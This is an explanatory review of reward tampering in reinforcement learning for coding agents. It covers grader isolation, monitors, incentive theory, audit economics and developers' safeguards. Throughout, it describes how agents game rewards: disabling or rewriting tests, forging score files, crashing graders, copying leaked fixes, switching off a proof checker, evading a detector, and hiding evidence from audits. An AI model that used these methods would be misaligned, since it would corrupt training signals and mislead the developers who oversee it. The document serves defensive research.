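# Defending the Reward Signal: Isolating the Grader and Monitoring Actions That Touch It

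## How reward is computed, and how a model can interfere with it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader rates the attempt with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program, a test suite or a model, and researchers also call it a verifier, evaluator, scorer or judge. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning for programming tasks in particular, because a computer can rate the submitted code by running it against tests, without a human reader.

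A coding model works by running commands and editing files. The grader that computes its reward consists of files, often on the same machine, so a model with enough access can raise its reward by interfering with the grader instead of doing the task.

### The training loop

FrogNano, a small coding model from Microsoft Research, illustrates the loop. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) start each task from a snapshot of a real software repository and add a problem statement, a reference solution and tests. Some tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the reference solution is in place. Others pass from the start and should still pass after the model's changes, which checks that the model hasn't broken working code. The model sees the problem statement and the repository, but not the reference solution or the newly written tests. It reads and edits files and runs commands over many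 turns until it stops. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The deliverable is the output the model is allowed to pass to the grader, in this case its changes to the repository.

The reward is usually all or nothing. In *SWE-Master* (2026), another recipe for training coding agents, a patch (a list of changed lines) earns 1 if it passes every test in both groups and 0 otherwise. Kim and colleagues run eight rollouts per task and compare them with one another:

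$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + 10^{-6}}$$

Here R is the length-adjusted reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the task's eight rollouts. The same A applies to every token the model produced in a rollout. The update makes those tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each update covers 32 tasks, or 256 rollouts.

Suppose seven attempts at a hard task fail honestly and the eighth gets a 1 by disabling the tests. Ignoring the length adjustment, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so A is about 2.6 for the eighth rollout and about −0.4 for each honest failure. The update reinforces the whole eighth rollout, including the commands that disabled the tests. A lone success among failures gets the largest A this formula can give, regardless of how the model obtained the 1.

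### A running example

For example, a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, might be asked to fix a small calendar library that gives the wrong weekday for some dates in leap years. The agent works in a container, a walled-off set of files and processes on a shared machine, which holds the library's repository. The set-up also includes a folder of hidden tests, a grading script and a file for the score. This layout follows *Task Structure*, from the documentation for Harbor, a framework for running agents on such tasks. In Harbor, a script called test.sh runs the tests and writes the result, typically 1 or 0, to a file called reward.txt.

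The reward pipeline is everything that turns the agent's work into a reward: the tests, reference answers, grader, logs and the file or message that carries the score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking the integrity of agent benchmarks, divides a benchmark run into six stages and derives seven integrity conditions from them. The calendar example goes through the same stages.

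During setup, the harness, which is the software that runs the agent and the task, starts the container and puts the repository in place. The agent is not yet running, but setup mistakes give it ways to cheat later. For example, the repository's version history may still contain the later change that fixed the leap-year bug, or a forgotten folder may contain a reference answer.

While the agent works, its permissions may allow it to edit visible tests, change the settings that select which tests run, replace a program that the grading script will call, or write its own score file. If it has a network connection, it can also look for the original fix online.

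If the deliverable is the whole container, the grader receives all of the agent's changes to it. A patch contains less, and the harness can filter it. In one of Kim and colleagues' evaluations, the harness overwrites every test file that the hidden tests also contain, so an agent's edits to those files don't affect the score. Edits to other test files remain during grading and can change the score.

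In the example, the harness grades the agent's work by copying in the hidden tests and running the script. The agent could not reach these tests earlier, but they now run alongside whatever it left behind, such as a modified library or a background process. If the harness treats a crash as "no test failed", the agent can earn the reward by crashing the script. A pipeline that fails closed gives no reward for a crash, a timeout or a malformed result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for measuring such exploits, scores this way and also logs attempts to crash or stall the grader. *SWE-Master* drops a rollout from the update if its container fails to start. This seems harmless because the model has not yet acted, but dropping rollouts that crash during grading would let a model avoid a score of 0 by causing a crash.

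The script then writes the score to a file, which the harness reads. Harbor's *Overview* places this file inside the container. An earlier design, Terminal-Bench, used a parser outside the task to turn the tests' printed output into a reward, but Harbor dropped it because it tangled the task's logic with the benchmark's. Neither arrangement is safe on its own. An agent with the right permissions can forge a file, and an outside parser still depends on text printed by programs inside the container. Harbor also has an optional setting that lets task authors run the agent and the grader as different operating-system users, so that file permissions can keep the agent away from the score.

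At reset, the harness saves the logs and destroys the container. If it reuses the container instead, a file left by one rollout can affect the next. Logs and feedback that reach later rollouts can also reveal the hidden tests.

### Tampering, leakage and weak tests

Reward tampering means raising the reward by changing the reward pipeline or its inputs instead of doing the task. As early as 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* distinguished reward gaming, where an agent exploits a badly specified reward function, from interference with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal analysis to study when agents have reason to tamper. It also excludes gaming from its definition of tampering, which it divides by target, either the reward function or the information that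 reaches it. In the calendar task, rewriting the grading script would tamper with the function, while feeding the intact script a forged test report would tamper with its input.

Suppose the agent cannot find the leap-year bug. If it changes the test settings so that failures count as passes, that is tampering. If it finds the later fix in the version history and copies it, that is leakage, which means the model has read answers, hidden tests or other protected material, without changing anything in the pipeline. It might also notice that the problem statement mentions a single date, and add a line that returns the correct weekday for that date only. If the hidden tests check no other date, the patch passes because the tests are weak, even though the grader works as designed. All three are reward hacking, which covers any high reward that a model earns against the intent of the task.

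Zheng and colleagues describe a real case of leakage in a task where the agent had to identify which telecom customer records belong together. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required output format. Its output passed ten tests and received a reward of 1.00. Another accepted run on the same task built its groups from the visible records and received the same reward, so the two runs could not be told apart by score.

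Tampering and leakage need separate defences. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the two separately on machine-learning tasks and found that protecting the grader's code left the test data readable, while blocking access to the data left the code open to edits. Pass rates also differ between the two. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) ran an automated review of rollouts by one of its models on training tasks. The review found retrieval of a ready-made solution in 4.32% of rollouts, and these passed 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for all rollouts. It found tampering with tests in 3.69% of rollouts, with a pass rate of 47.29%, and tampering with the evaluation harness in 8.25%, with a pass rate of 41.47%. The team had already hardened these environments and takes the low pass rates as a sign that the hardening worked. That may be right, but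 the figures would look much the same if the model tampered mostly on tasks it was failing anyway.

Tampering is hard to distinguish from exploiting weak tests when the deliverable is itself a program, as it nearly always is in coding. A grader usually has to run the submitted code to test it, and that code may run inside the test process, with the same powers as the tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes submissions that use this to keep the tests from checking correctness at all. Zheng and colleagues report a subtler case in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, which are checked by a small trusted program called the kernel. The grader was isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the agent's patch contained an invalid proof and a setting that switched off the kernel check, and the run received full reward. The agent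 broke no access rule, because the setting was part of the patch, which was the only thing it was allowed to submit.

A workable criterion for tampering is whether the submitted code changes how the grader computes the reward or only gives it bad work to measure. By this criterion, the Lean patch is tampering and the one-date calendar patch is not. Kim and colleagues also count a patch as hacking if it catches and discards the reported error without fixing its cause. Such a patch hides a failure from the tests by changing the library, so it counts as exploiting weak tests rather than tampering.

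### Reward-proximal actions

A reward-proximal action is any action, other than submitting the work, that reads or writes part of the reward pipeline. Examples include opening a test file and editing the grading script. The term does not imply that the agent did anything wrong, because agents routinely touch the pipeline while doing honest work.

Suppose a visible test in the calendar repository fails after the agent's edit. The agent opens the test file to see the date it covers and the expected weekday, as any programmer would. Kim and colleagues use a language model to judge suspicious rollouts, and reading visible tests is among the patterns it must not flag. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) likewise does not count an agent as hacking if it inspects the test files without editing them.

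Editing a test can be just as innocent. If the task were to make the library return full weekday names instead of abbreviations, every visible test that expects "Tue" would have to change. Kim and colleagues describe a real case from the mathematics library SymPy. The reference solution removed an error that the library used to raise, so an existing test that expected the error was now wrong, and the agent was right to rewrite it. They accept an edited test if the reference solution passes it. About five of their judgments on weakened tests are borderline, because the agent's new test is as strict as the old one but matches an incorrect fix.

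*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* instead counts every edit to its test files as hacking, even when the agent's answer is correct. This matches a policy, given to some of its agents, that forbids such edits whatever the outcome. Both conventions are defensible, but they produce different hacking rates from the same behaviour, so readers comparing rates across papers need to check which one each paper uses.

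An attempt to interfere may also fail. In the Lean run, the agent had earlier tried to edit a stored build file and given up, and the attempt did not affect the reward.

### Two defences

Isolation removes the opportunity to tamper. Developers arrange files, permissions, processes and networks so that the model can reach the reward pipeline only through the deliverable. For the calendar task, this could mean a second container that receives only the agent's patch, holds clean copies of the tests and the script, and stores the score where the agent can't access it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) lists isolation as one way to prevent tampering but says it is unlikely to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. An isolated grader can also reward work that doesn't deserve it, as happened in the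 Lean and customer-record cases, where both graders were isolated and both gave full reward.

A monitor is a rule, classifier or model that examines a run (its commands, file edits, network requests and final patch) and flags suspected tampering. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates scoring, which assigns credit, from verification, which supplies evidence that the credit was earned legitimately. Monitoring is a form of verification. In training, developers can penalize a flagged rollout by lowering its reward or screen it out by dropping it from the update. A good monitor has high recall, the share of tampering runs it flags, and a low false-positive rate, the share of honest runs it flags. Because tampering is often rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many wrong flags. If 40 of 1,000 rollouts involve tampering, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive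 rate flags 36 of them along with 48 honest ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

Other responses to reward hacking include better tests, changed prompts and different training objectives.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on isolation and monitoring takes several forms, which answer different questions.

- Theory can say under which assumptions an agent has the means and the incentive to tamper. It cannot say how often a given model will.
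- Developers' accounts of their own systems show what companies build and what they noticed while training at scale, though outsiders can seldom check them.
- Experiments on fixed models, whose parameters do not change during the study, can establish whether a particular lock stops a particular attack, how much a detector catches and what either costs in running time. They cannot show how a model would adapt to the defence under training.
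- Audits of benchmark tasks and recorded runs can find how many tasks leave a route open and how many runs used one. The two counts differ, as the honest run on the customer-record task illustrates.
- Training experiments put a model through reinforcement learning with a defence in place. Only they can test whether the model learns the task, keeps tampering or learns to tamper in ways the monitor misses.
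- Incidents in real training and evaluation show which failures occur outside a planned experiment. They give no rate, since nobody knows how many similar failures went unnoticed.

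## What theory says about removing the opportunity or the incentive

An agent has a reason to tamper with its reward only if it can reach the reward pipeline and gains by interfering with it. Isolation removes the access, while monitoring backed by a penalty and some changes to the learning algorithm remove the gain. Most of the theory on these defences predates today's coding agents and concerns an idealized agent that maximizes its reward.

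### Early proposals

Reinforcement learning theory usually treats the reward as something the environment gives the agent. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward. An agent that can act broadly enough could change that hardware or software. For example, an agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts its score. They considered this kind of reward hacking particularly hard to avoid.

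"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests, among other approaches, careful engineering, which includes formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), practical testing, and a sandbox that separates the agent from its reward signal. The paper says this can't be expected to catch every bug.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses that developers deliberately plant, with an alarm that stops the agent if it exploits them. In the calendar task, a trip wire could be a writable score file that the grader never reads. Any attempt to write a 1 there would show that the agent was trying to cheat. They warned that a capable agent might recognize the trap, leave it alone and do subtler harm elsewhere. A trip wire that never goes off is therefore weak evidence that the agent is honest.

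Other suggestions in the paper change what the agent gains. One is to cap the reward, which would not help in coding tasks, where the maximum is already 1 and a forged 1 counts as much as an earned one. "Model lookahead" rewards an agent for the future states it plans to bring about, so the designer can penalize a plan to overwrite the reward function before the agent carries it out. "Reward pretraining" fixes the reward function before the agent starts acting, so the agent can't corrupt the feedback that trains the function, but the designer can't use new feedback to correct the function either. The paper sketches these ideas briefly and reports no experiments on them.

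### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues made such ideas precise with causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can affect and what it gains from. A square represents the agent's decision, a diamond a reward it tries to maximize, and a circle anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

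An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. In a diagram, a chain of arrows must run from a decision, through the event, to a reward. If no such chain exists, the agent has no incentive to cause the event, however capable it is. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible, and its actual strength may be zero.

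Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the resulting state of the world, Θ₂ the reward function in force at that point, and R₂ the reward. The agent can influence R₂ through honest work, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, or by tampering with the reward function, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, and an agent that maximizes R₂ has no reason to prefer the honest path.

In practice, a reward function rarely has access to the true state of the world and instead receives an observation, such as a camera image or a test report. An agent that tampers with this input, as with the forged test report in the calendar task, influences its reward along a path through the observation instead of through Θ₂.

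Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering with a gridworld, a simple simulated board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds to have a reward weight of +1 and rocks −1, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on a square that represents the user, both weights change to their intended values. Two other squares hold the weights, and stepping on one flips that weight between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives sets both weights to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

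In the version with input tampering, the agent and its reward function receive a view of only four nearby squares. Certain squares on the board add a fake diamond to this view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

### Isolation as a missing arrow

Isolation removes the arrows that lead to the reward function. One runs directly from the agent's action. Another runs through the state of the world, because an action can leave behind something that changes the reward function later, such as a background process that waits for the grading script to appear. If developers remove both, the agent's decisions can no longer affect the reward function, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with it, however capable it is.

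This guarantee holds only if the diagram matches the real system, which theory cannot show. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that the agent and the grader share no writable folder, that no process survives into grading, and that the container software has no exploitable bug. Developers can support these claims only by inspecting and attacking the system. An agent that gets past the isolation has found a path that the designers did not know about and so left out of the diagram.

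Even an isolated grader has to receive the agent's deliverable, because the reward must depend on the agent's work. An agent can therefore tamper with the grader's input through the deliverable. The Lean patch switched off the proof check this way, even though the grader was isolated.

### Leaving the path but removing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues concentrate on agents that could tamper but gain nothing by it. In one design, which they call current-reward-function optimization, the agent imagines the outcomes of its plans and scores them with the reward function it has now. A standard agent at time k maximizes the first of these sums, and the redesigned agent the second:

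$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here m is the last time step. The second sum does not include later reward functions, so the agent gains nothing directly by rewriting them.

They may still matter indirectly. If an agent foresees that a new reward function will change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent any change, including a correction. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids the user and the weight squares and keeps gathering rocks. Another version of the agent plans as if it would always keep its current reward function. It has no reason to seek or avoid a change, so it doesn't avoid the user or touch the weights, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

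The result for this second version assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward for a state depends on that state alone. The first assumption fails if, for example, other parties can read the reward function, because the agent might then rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

A different design treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact, which the agent can learn about but can't change. In the gridworld, this agent goes straight to the user for information. It may also seek information by unwelcome means, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of forcefully interrogating the user. The designer must specify in advance how the user's feedback relates to their wishes. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

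Designers can deal with input tampering by making the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens can still keep track of where the real diamonds are, so the picture earns it no reward. The reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

These designs suit agents that plan with an explicit model of the world and an explicit objective. The training loop for coding models has neither, and reinforces a rollout according to whatever score the pipeline outputs. A harness that restores the original tests before grading is a simpler way to approximate the effect of current-reward-function optimization, because the score then depends on the tests as they were before the rollout.

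### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, change the learning algorithm itself. They replace the ordinary reward with approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action would be, counting its long-term consequences. Because the score already covers the future, the agent only has to learn which action gets the highest approval in each state. One step of training works as follows:

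1. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, draws an action at random according to its current probabilities, and the agent carries it out.
2. The policy independently draws another action, called the query, which the agent does not carry out.
3. The supervisor scores the query. The score reaches the agent through a channel that the executed action may have corrupted.
4. The algorithm uses the score to make the query more or less likely in future.

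Suppose the agent chooses between working and tampering with equal probability. The supervisor gives working a 1 and tampering a 0, but each act of tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. In ordinary training, the supervisor scores the action the agent took, so working gets 1, tampering gets 10, and the agent learns to tamper.

With decoupling, the agent gets the extra 10 in half of all steps, regardless of the query. Queries about working get 6 on average and queries about tampering get 5. Both averages are too high, but the difference between them is still 1, as the supervisor intended, so the agent learns to work.

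The general argument takes one line. Let δ(s,k) be the supervisor's true score for query k in state s, c the corruption caused by the executed action, and π the policy. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

∇ log π(k|s) is the change in the model's parameters that makes k more likely. The corruption forms a separate term because the agent draws the executed action and the query independently. The last factor in that term is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without corruption.

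This proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. If tampering in the example added 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries would average 5 and queries about working would stay at 1, so the agent would learn to tamper. If the corruption always replaced the score with a constant, the agent could learn nothing.

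### The test in REALab

The same group tested the method in *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built for studying tampering. Ordinary simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel it can't touch, but REALab stores the reward in physical objects inside the world. For example, the distance between two blocks represents a number, which the agent can change by pushing a block. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

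In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
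| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard families of learning algorithms. The last row is the benchmark because an agent trained on the true reward gains nothing from moving the blocks. That agent still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, and the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched this rate.

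Much of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that optimizes approval one step at a time tampers when its normal route brings it near the blocks, but it doesn't seek out chances to do so. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering rate from 18% to 6% in one family and from 26% to 12% in the other. These are averages over two training runs, and the rate for standard reinforcement learning varied by 20% between runs. REALab does not strictly satisfy the assumption behind the proof, so the experiment gives some evidence that the method tolerates violations.

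The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network trained beforehand on the true reward, so it could give accurate approval for any action without human effort over roughly 100 million steps of training. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term consequences of actions the agent never took. This is a serious obstacle for a coding agent, because its reward normally comes from running the finished work, and there is no finished work to run when the queried action is never executed.

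### When a monitor deters tampering

A monitor can discourage tampering without any change to the learning algorithm, provided that honest work pays better on average. Suppose successful tampering earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −P if the monitor catches it, which happens with probability d. The average payoff from tampering is

$$(1-d)\cdot 1+d\cdot(-P)=1-d(1+P)$$

If honest work earns s on average, it pays more than tampering only when

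$$d>\frac{1-s}{1+P}$$

With all-or-nothing rewards, s is the model's honest success rate. If the penalty P is 1, the monitor has to catch more than 32.5% of tampering on a task that the model solves honestly 35% of the time, and more than 47.5% on a task that it solves honestly 5% of the time. The monitor therefore has to catch the largest share of tampering on the hardest tasks, where an honest attempt earns little.

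A larger penalty reduces the share of tampering that the monitor must catch. If the developer sets the reward of a flagged rollout to 0, then P = 0, and the monitor must catch more than 95% of tampering on the hard task. With P = 9, it needs to catch only 9.5%. Both values occur in practice. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of a monitor for code generation, multiplies the monitor's score, which lies between 0 and 1, by 1 or 10 and subtracts the result from the reward. For a passing run with the highest score, these multipliers correspond to P = 0 and P = 9.

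Large penalties look attractive in this formula because it leaves out false positives. If the monitor also flags a share f of honest runs and gives each of them −P, honest work earns s − f(s + P), and the condition becomes

$$d>\frac{1-s+f(s+P)}{1+P}$$

A false-positive rate of 5% is realistic, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses it as the threshold for monitors in training experiments. On the hard task with P = 1, that rate raises the required detection rate only slightly, from 47.5% to about 50%. With P = 9, the required detection rate is only 14%, but honest work earns about −0.40 on average, so the model does better by giving up if the monitor never flags an empty submission.

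The formula also uses a single value of d, although a model may have several ways to tamper and the monitor may catch some more often than others. Suppose a model uses ten methods equally often, and the monitor catches nine of them 90% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time. Its overall recall is 82%, above the 47.5% the hard task requires. But the tenth method still earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.05 for honest work, so training favours it. The inequality has to hold for the method the monitor catches least often, including methods the model has not yet discovered.

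The detector in the REALab experiment failed in this way. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize tampering, subtracted a penalty in proportion to its estimate, and ended the episode if the estimate exceeded 50%. When tested on an agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. It also never cut short an episode of the agent trained on the true reward. The agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, alternating between the two. It tampered in 84% of all episodes and did so without being cut off in 46%, so the detector stopped only about 45% of the episodes with tampering.

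Uesato and colleagues recommend combining a detector with an algorithm that doesn't reward undetected tampering. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a finished model. This use can also fail, because an agent that tampers detectably early in training may later learn to do it in ways the detector misses, leading the developers to think the problem has gone away.

### Random audits of an agent that can hide evidence

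Thorough checks can be too expensive to run on every rollout. Law enforcement has the same problem, and the standard result in economics (Becker, 1968) is that severe sanctions can make up for rare inspections. Gans and Holden (2026) extend this reasoning to AI agents in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action. If it chooses the unauthorized one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting its command history.

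They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn before it acts whether an audit will take place.
- The developer can make the sanction as large as necessary, instead of only withholding the reward for the task.

In the deterrence inequality, the detection rate d is now the probability of an audit multiplied by the probability that the audit finds the evidence. If the evidence always survives and the penalty is P = 99, auditing 1% of rollouts is enough to deter tampering on the task with a 5% honest success rate.

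If the agent can erase the evidence, the second probability falls to zero and so does d. Gans and Holden show that when the agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no audit rate or sanction will deter every type of agent. In the terms used here, if erasing the records reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, tampering still earns a certain 0.9, however large the penalty. The developer has to protect the records, make concealment harder, or reduce the advantage of tampering over the agent's authorized alternatives. Storing logs where the agent can't write to them protects the records, so this kind of monitoring depends on isolation.

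An agent that can find out about audits in advance can limit its tampering to unaudited runs. Let a be the probability of an audit and q the amount by which finding out reduces the agent's payoff. Tampering only in unaudited runs earns more than constant honesty whenever (1 − a)(1 − s) is greater than q. The penalty does not appear in this condition because the agent never incurs it. Gans and Holden accordingly find a minimum audit rate that does not fall as the penalty grows, and rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to such an agent.

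The limit on sanctions matters most for tasks that have no authorized solution. If an agent earns 0 for stopping and at worst 0 for being caught tampering, it loses nothing by tampering and gains whenever it escapes detection. Gans and Holden argue that this incentive contributed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. One remedy they analyse is to give the agent some credit for stopping.

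More auditing can also make the remaining violations harder to find. In Gans and Holden's model, it deters some agents, but those that still commit violations work harder to hide them, so audits can catch a smaller share of these agents. A developer who audits more and sees fewer flags therefore can't tell from the drop alone whether the model is tampering less or hiding it better.

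## How developers separate the grader from the model

In 2026, several developers described their isolation measures in technical reports on new models and benchmarks. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents in 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own files, tools and grader.

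These developers seldom trained a second model without the safeguards for comparison, and they could count only the tampering they noticed. Their reports are good evidence that a model has a way to tamper with its reward, but weaker evidence of how much tampering a given safeguard prevents.

### Before the run

The calendar library's version history is a series of commits, which are saved states of the project. The task starts from an old commit, and a later one contains the fix for the leap-year bug. Zarov and colleagues rebuild each repository so that the agent can't reach anything after the starting commit. Several public task sets had left the fixes accessible. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE came with the full history, including the real fix. In SWE-smith, each bug was an uncommitted edit, so an agent could display and undo it with ordinary version-control commands.

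Deleting the whole history would be simpler, but it would remove the old commits that programmers read to find out why code looks the way it does. Kim and colleagues treat reading these commits as normal debugging, and their judge's most common false positives come from confusing it with reading the future fix. Some projects also get their version number from tags, which are labels on commits, and fail to build without them. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, therefore keeps older tags under its ordinary policy and removes all tags only under a stricter one.

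Answers can also survive outside the repository's history. A task's creators usually check that it is solvable by applying the reference solution and building the project, which can leave behind compiled files and logs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two large models, describes removing build logs, grader output, leftover patches and compiled project files. Xiaomi also cleans caches outside the repository but keeps third-party packages so the agent can rebuild the project offline.

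A leftover folder can let an agent bypass a task's restrictions. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the researchers withheld build tools so that agents could test their inputs only by submitting them to a server. But the files for one of the ten tasks came from a snapshot taken after a build, and in 27 of the 36 runs on that task, the agent found the compiled program and ran it directly.

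A model can also get the fix over the network, so cleaning a repository's history can move the leakage there without ending it. After Zarov and colleagues cleaned OpenSWE's history, they audited 66 sessions and found that 24 had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Cutting off the network closes this route, but some tasks need to install packages or download models. Zarov and colleagues instead send all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that decides which requests to let through:

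1. The environment sets itself up under a permissive policy, which lets it copy repositories and install packages.
2. Before the agent's first command, the environment switches to a stricter policy, and the proxy closes every connection opened under the old one.
3. The proxy checks each request against a list of rules on the site, the path and the type of request. It refuses anything that no rule allows.
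4. A refused request fails at once with a reason, so the agent's tools don't hang.

Such rules must account for the task as well as the site. A public package registry may be harmless in general, but it can also supply a later version of the library the agent has to repair. For some tasks, Zarov and colleagues therefore block the task's own project and its copies before they allow the rest of the registry.

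### While the agent works

File permissions can protect the parts of grading that an agent might reach. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) lists these as the tests, the tools they run, the files they read and the reports they produce. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) runs each agent without administrator rights in a disposable container with a read-only environment. A read-only environment suits tasks where the agent only analyses code. An agent that has to change code needs some writable space. The vulnerability study makes the file system read-only except for the task folder and two temporary folders.

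Zarov and colleagues give their agents administrator rights, which let them rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, including the system's own tools. They therefore treat everything inside it as untrusted. Reference answers stay on a server outside, and hidden tests enter only when the server grades a submission. The server also requests a list of the tools and the graded input files, with the time each file last changed, and compares it with a list from setup. Linux records both a modification time, which an agent can reset, and a change time, which an agent could forge only if it had permission to set the clock. The server can therefore still detect a replaced file.

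Programs inside the sandbox produce the list for this check, so an agent could hide its changes by replacing several of those programs in a coordinated way. Zarov and colleagues have not seen this happen. They record every command in logs kept outside the sandbox, so a search of the logs would reveal the replacement.

Some environments reveal protected material even when the agent makes no effort to find it. In one task set, the feedback on a failed submission listed every hidden test by name. Other environments exposed reference answers in error messages or in data attached to a tool's output. The affected environments now report only whether an answer is correct, its score and some counts.

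Developers can also check commands before they run. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report by IQuest Research on a 320-billion-parameter model, describes three layers of protection:

- Environment preparation removes solutions and cleans the version history. For tasks that ask the agent to recreate a program, the developers build a new container with only the compiled program and its documentation, so there is no original repository to clean.
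- Execution-time checks restrict the network or intercept the agent's tool calls. They block attempts to fetch existing solutions, the project's later code or hidden tests. The agent receives an explicit message and can continue by other means.
- Audits of finished rollouts combine fixed rules with a language model's judgment. The developers exclude confirmed hacking from training and use the cases to improve the blocking rules.

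IQuest's developers base their blocking rules on hacking they have already observed, so a new method can get past the checks until an audit finds it.

### At hand-in

When the agent stops, its background processes may still be running and its settings may still be in force. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, had to deal with both, because their benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks grades each attempt in the agent's own container. The grader is a language model with a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. It reads the record of the attempt, inspects and runs the code, and decides whether the attempt meets each criterion. The benchmark has the following safeguards:

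| Safeguard | Route it closes |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader can reach only the servers that run their models | Looking up the answer online |
| The repository has no history beyond the starting state | Copying a later fix |
| The rubric enters the container after the agent's turn | Reading the criteria in advance |
| Test results are only evidence, which the grader sees next to the agent's changes | Rewriting tests so that they pass |
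| Labels mark test output as separate from the grader's instructions | Printing text that imitates those instructions |
| The harness stops leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks and after the grader finishes | Changing files during grading |
| The grader ignores instruction files and extensions in the workspace | Leaving instructions for the grader |
| The harness records changes without trusting the repository's settings | Hiding an edit from the grader |
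| The grade comes from the grader's own output | Forging a grade file |
| The harness compares the grader program with its official release | Replacing the grader |
| The harness records tamper flags, such as altered system packages or a score file that exists before grading | None directly, but it preserves evidence |

The harness in sudo L7 records an agent's changes without relying on the repository's own settings. In the calendar task, an agent could edit the test settings file and then add it to version control's ignore list. An ordinary report of the agent's changes might then omit the edit, but the harness's record still includes it.

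Hidden tests added only at grading time still need some protection if the agent can submit more than once. Zarov and colleagues copy the tests into a randomly named folder for each submission and delete them after grading, so the agent can't read them between attempts.

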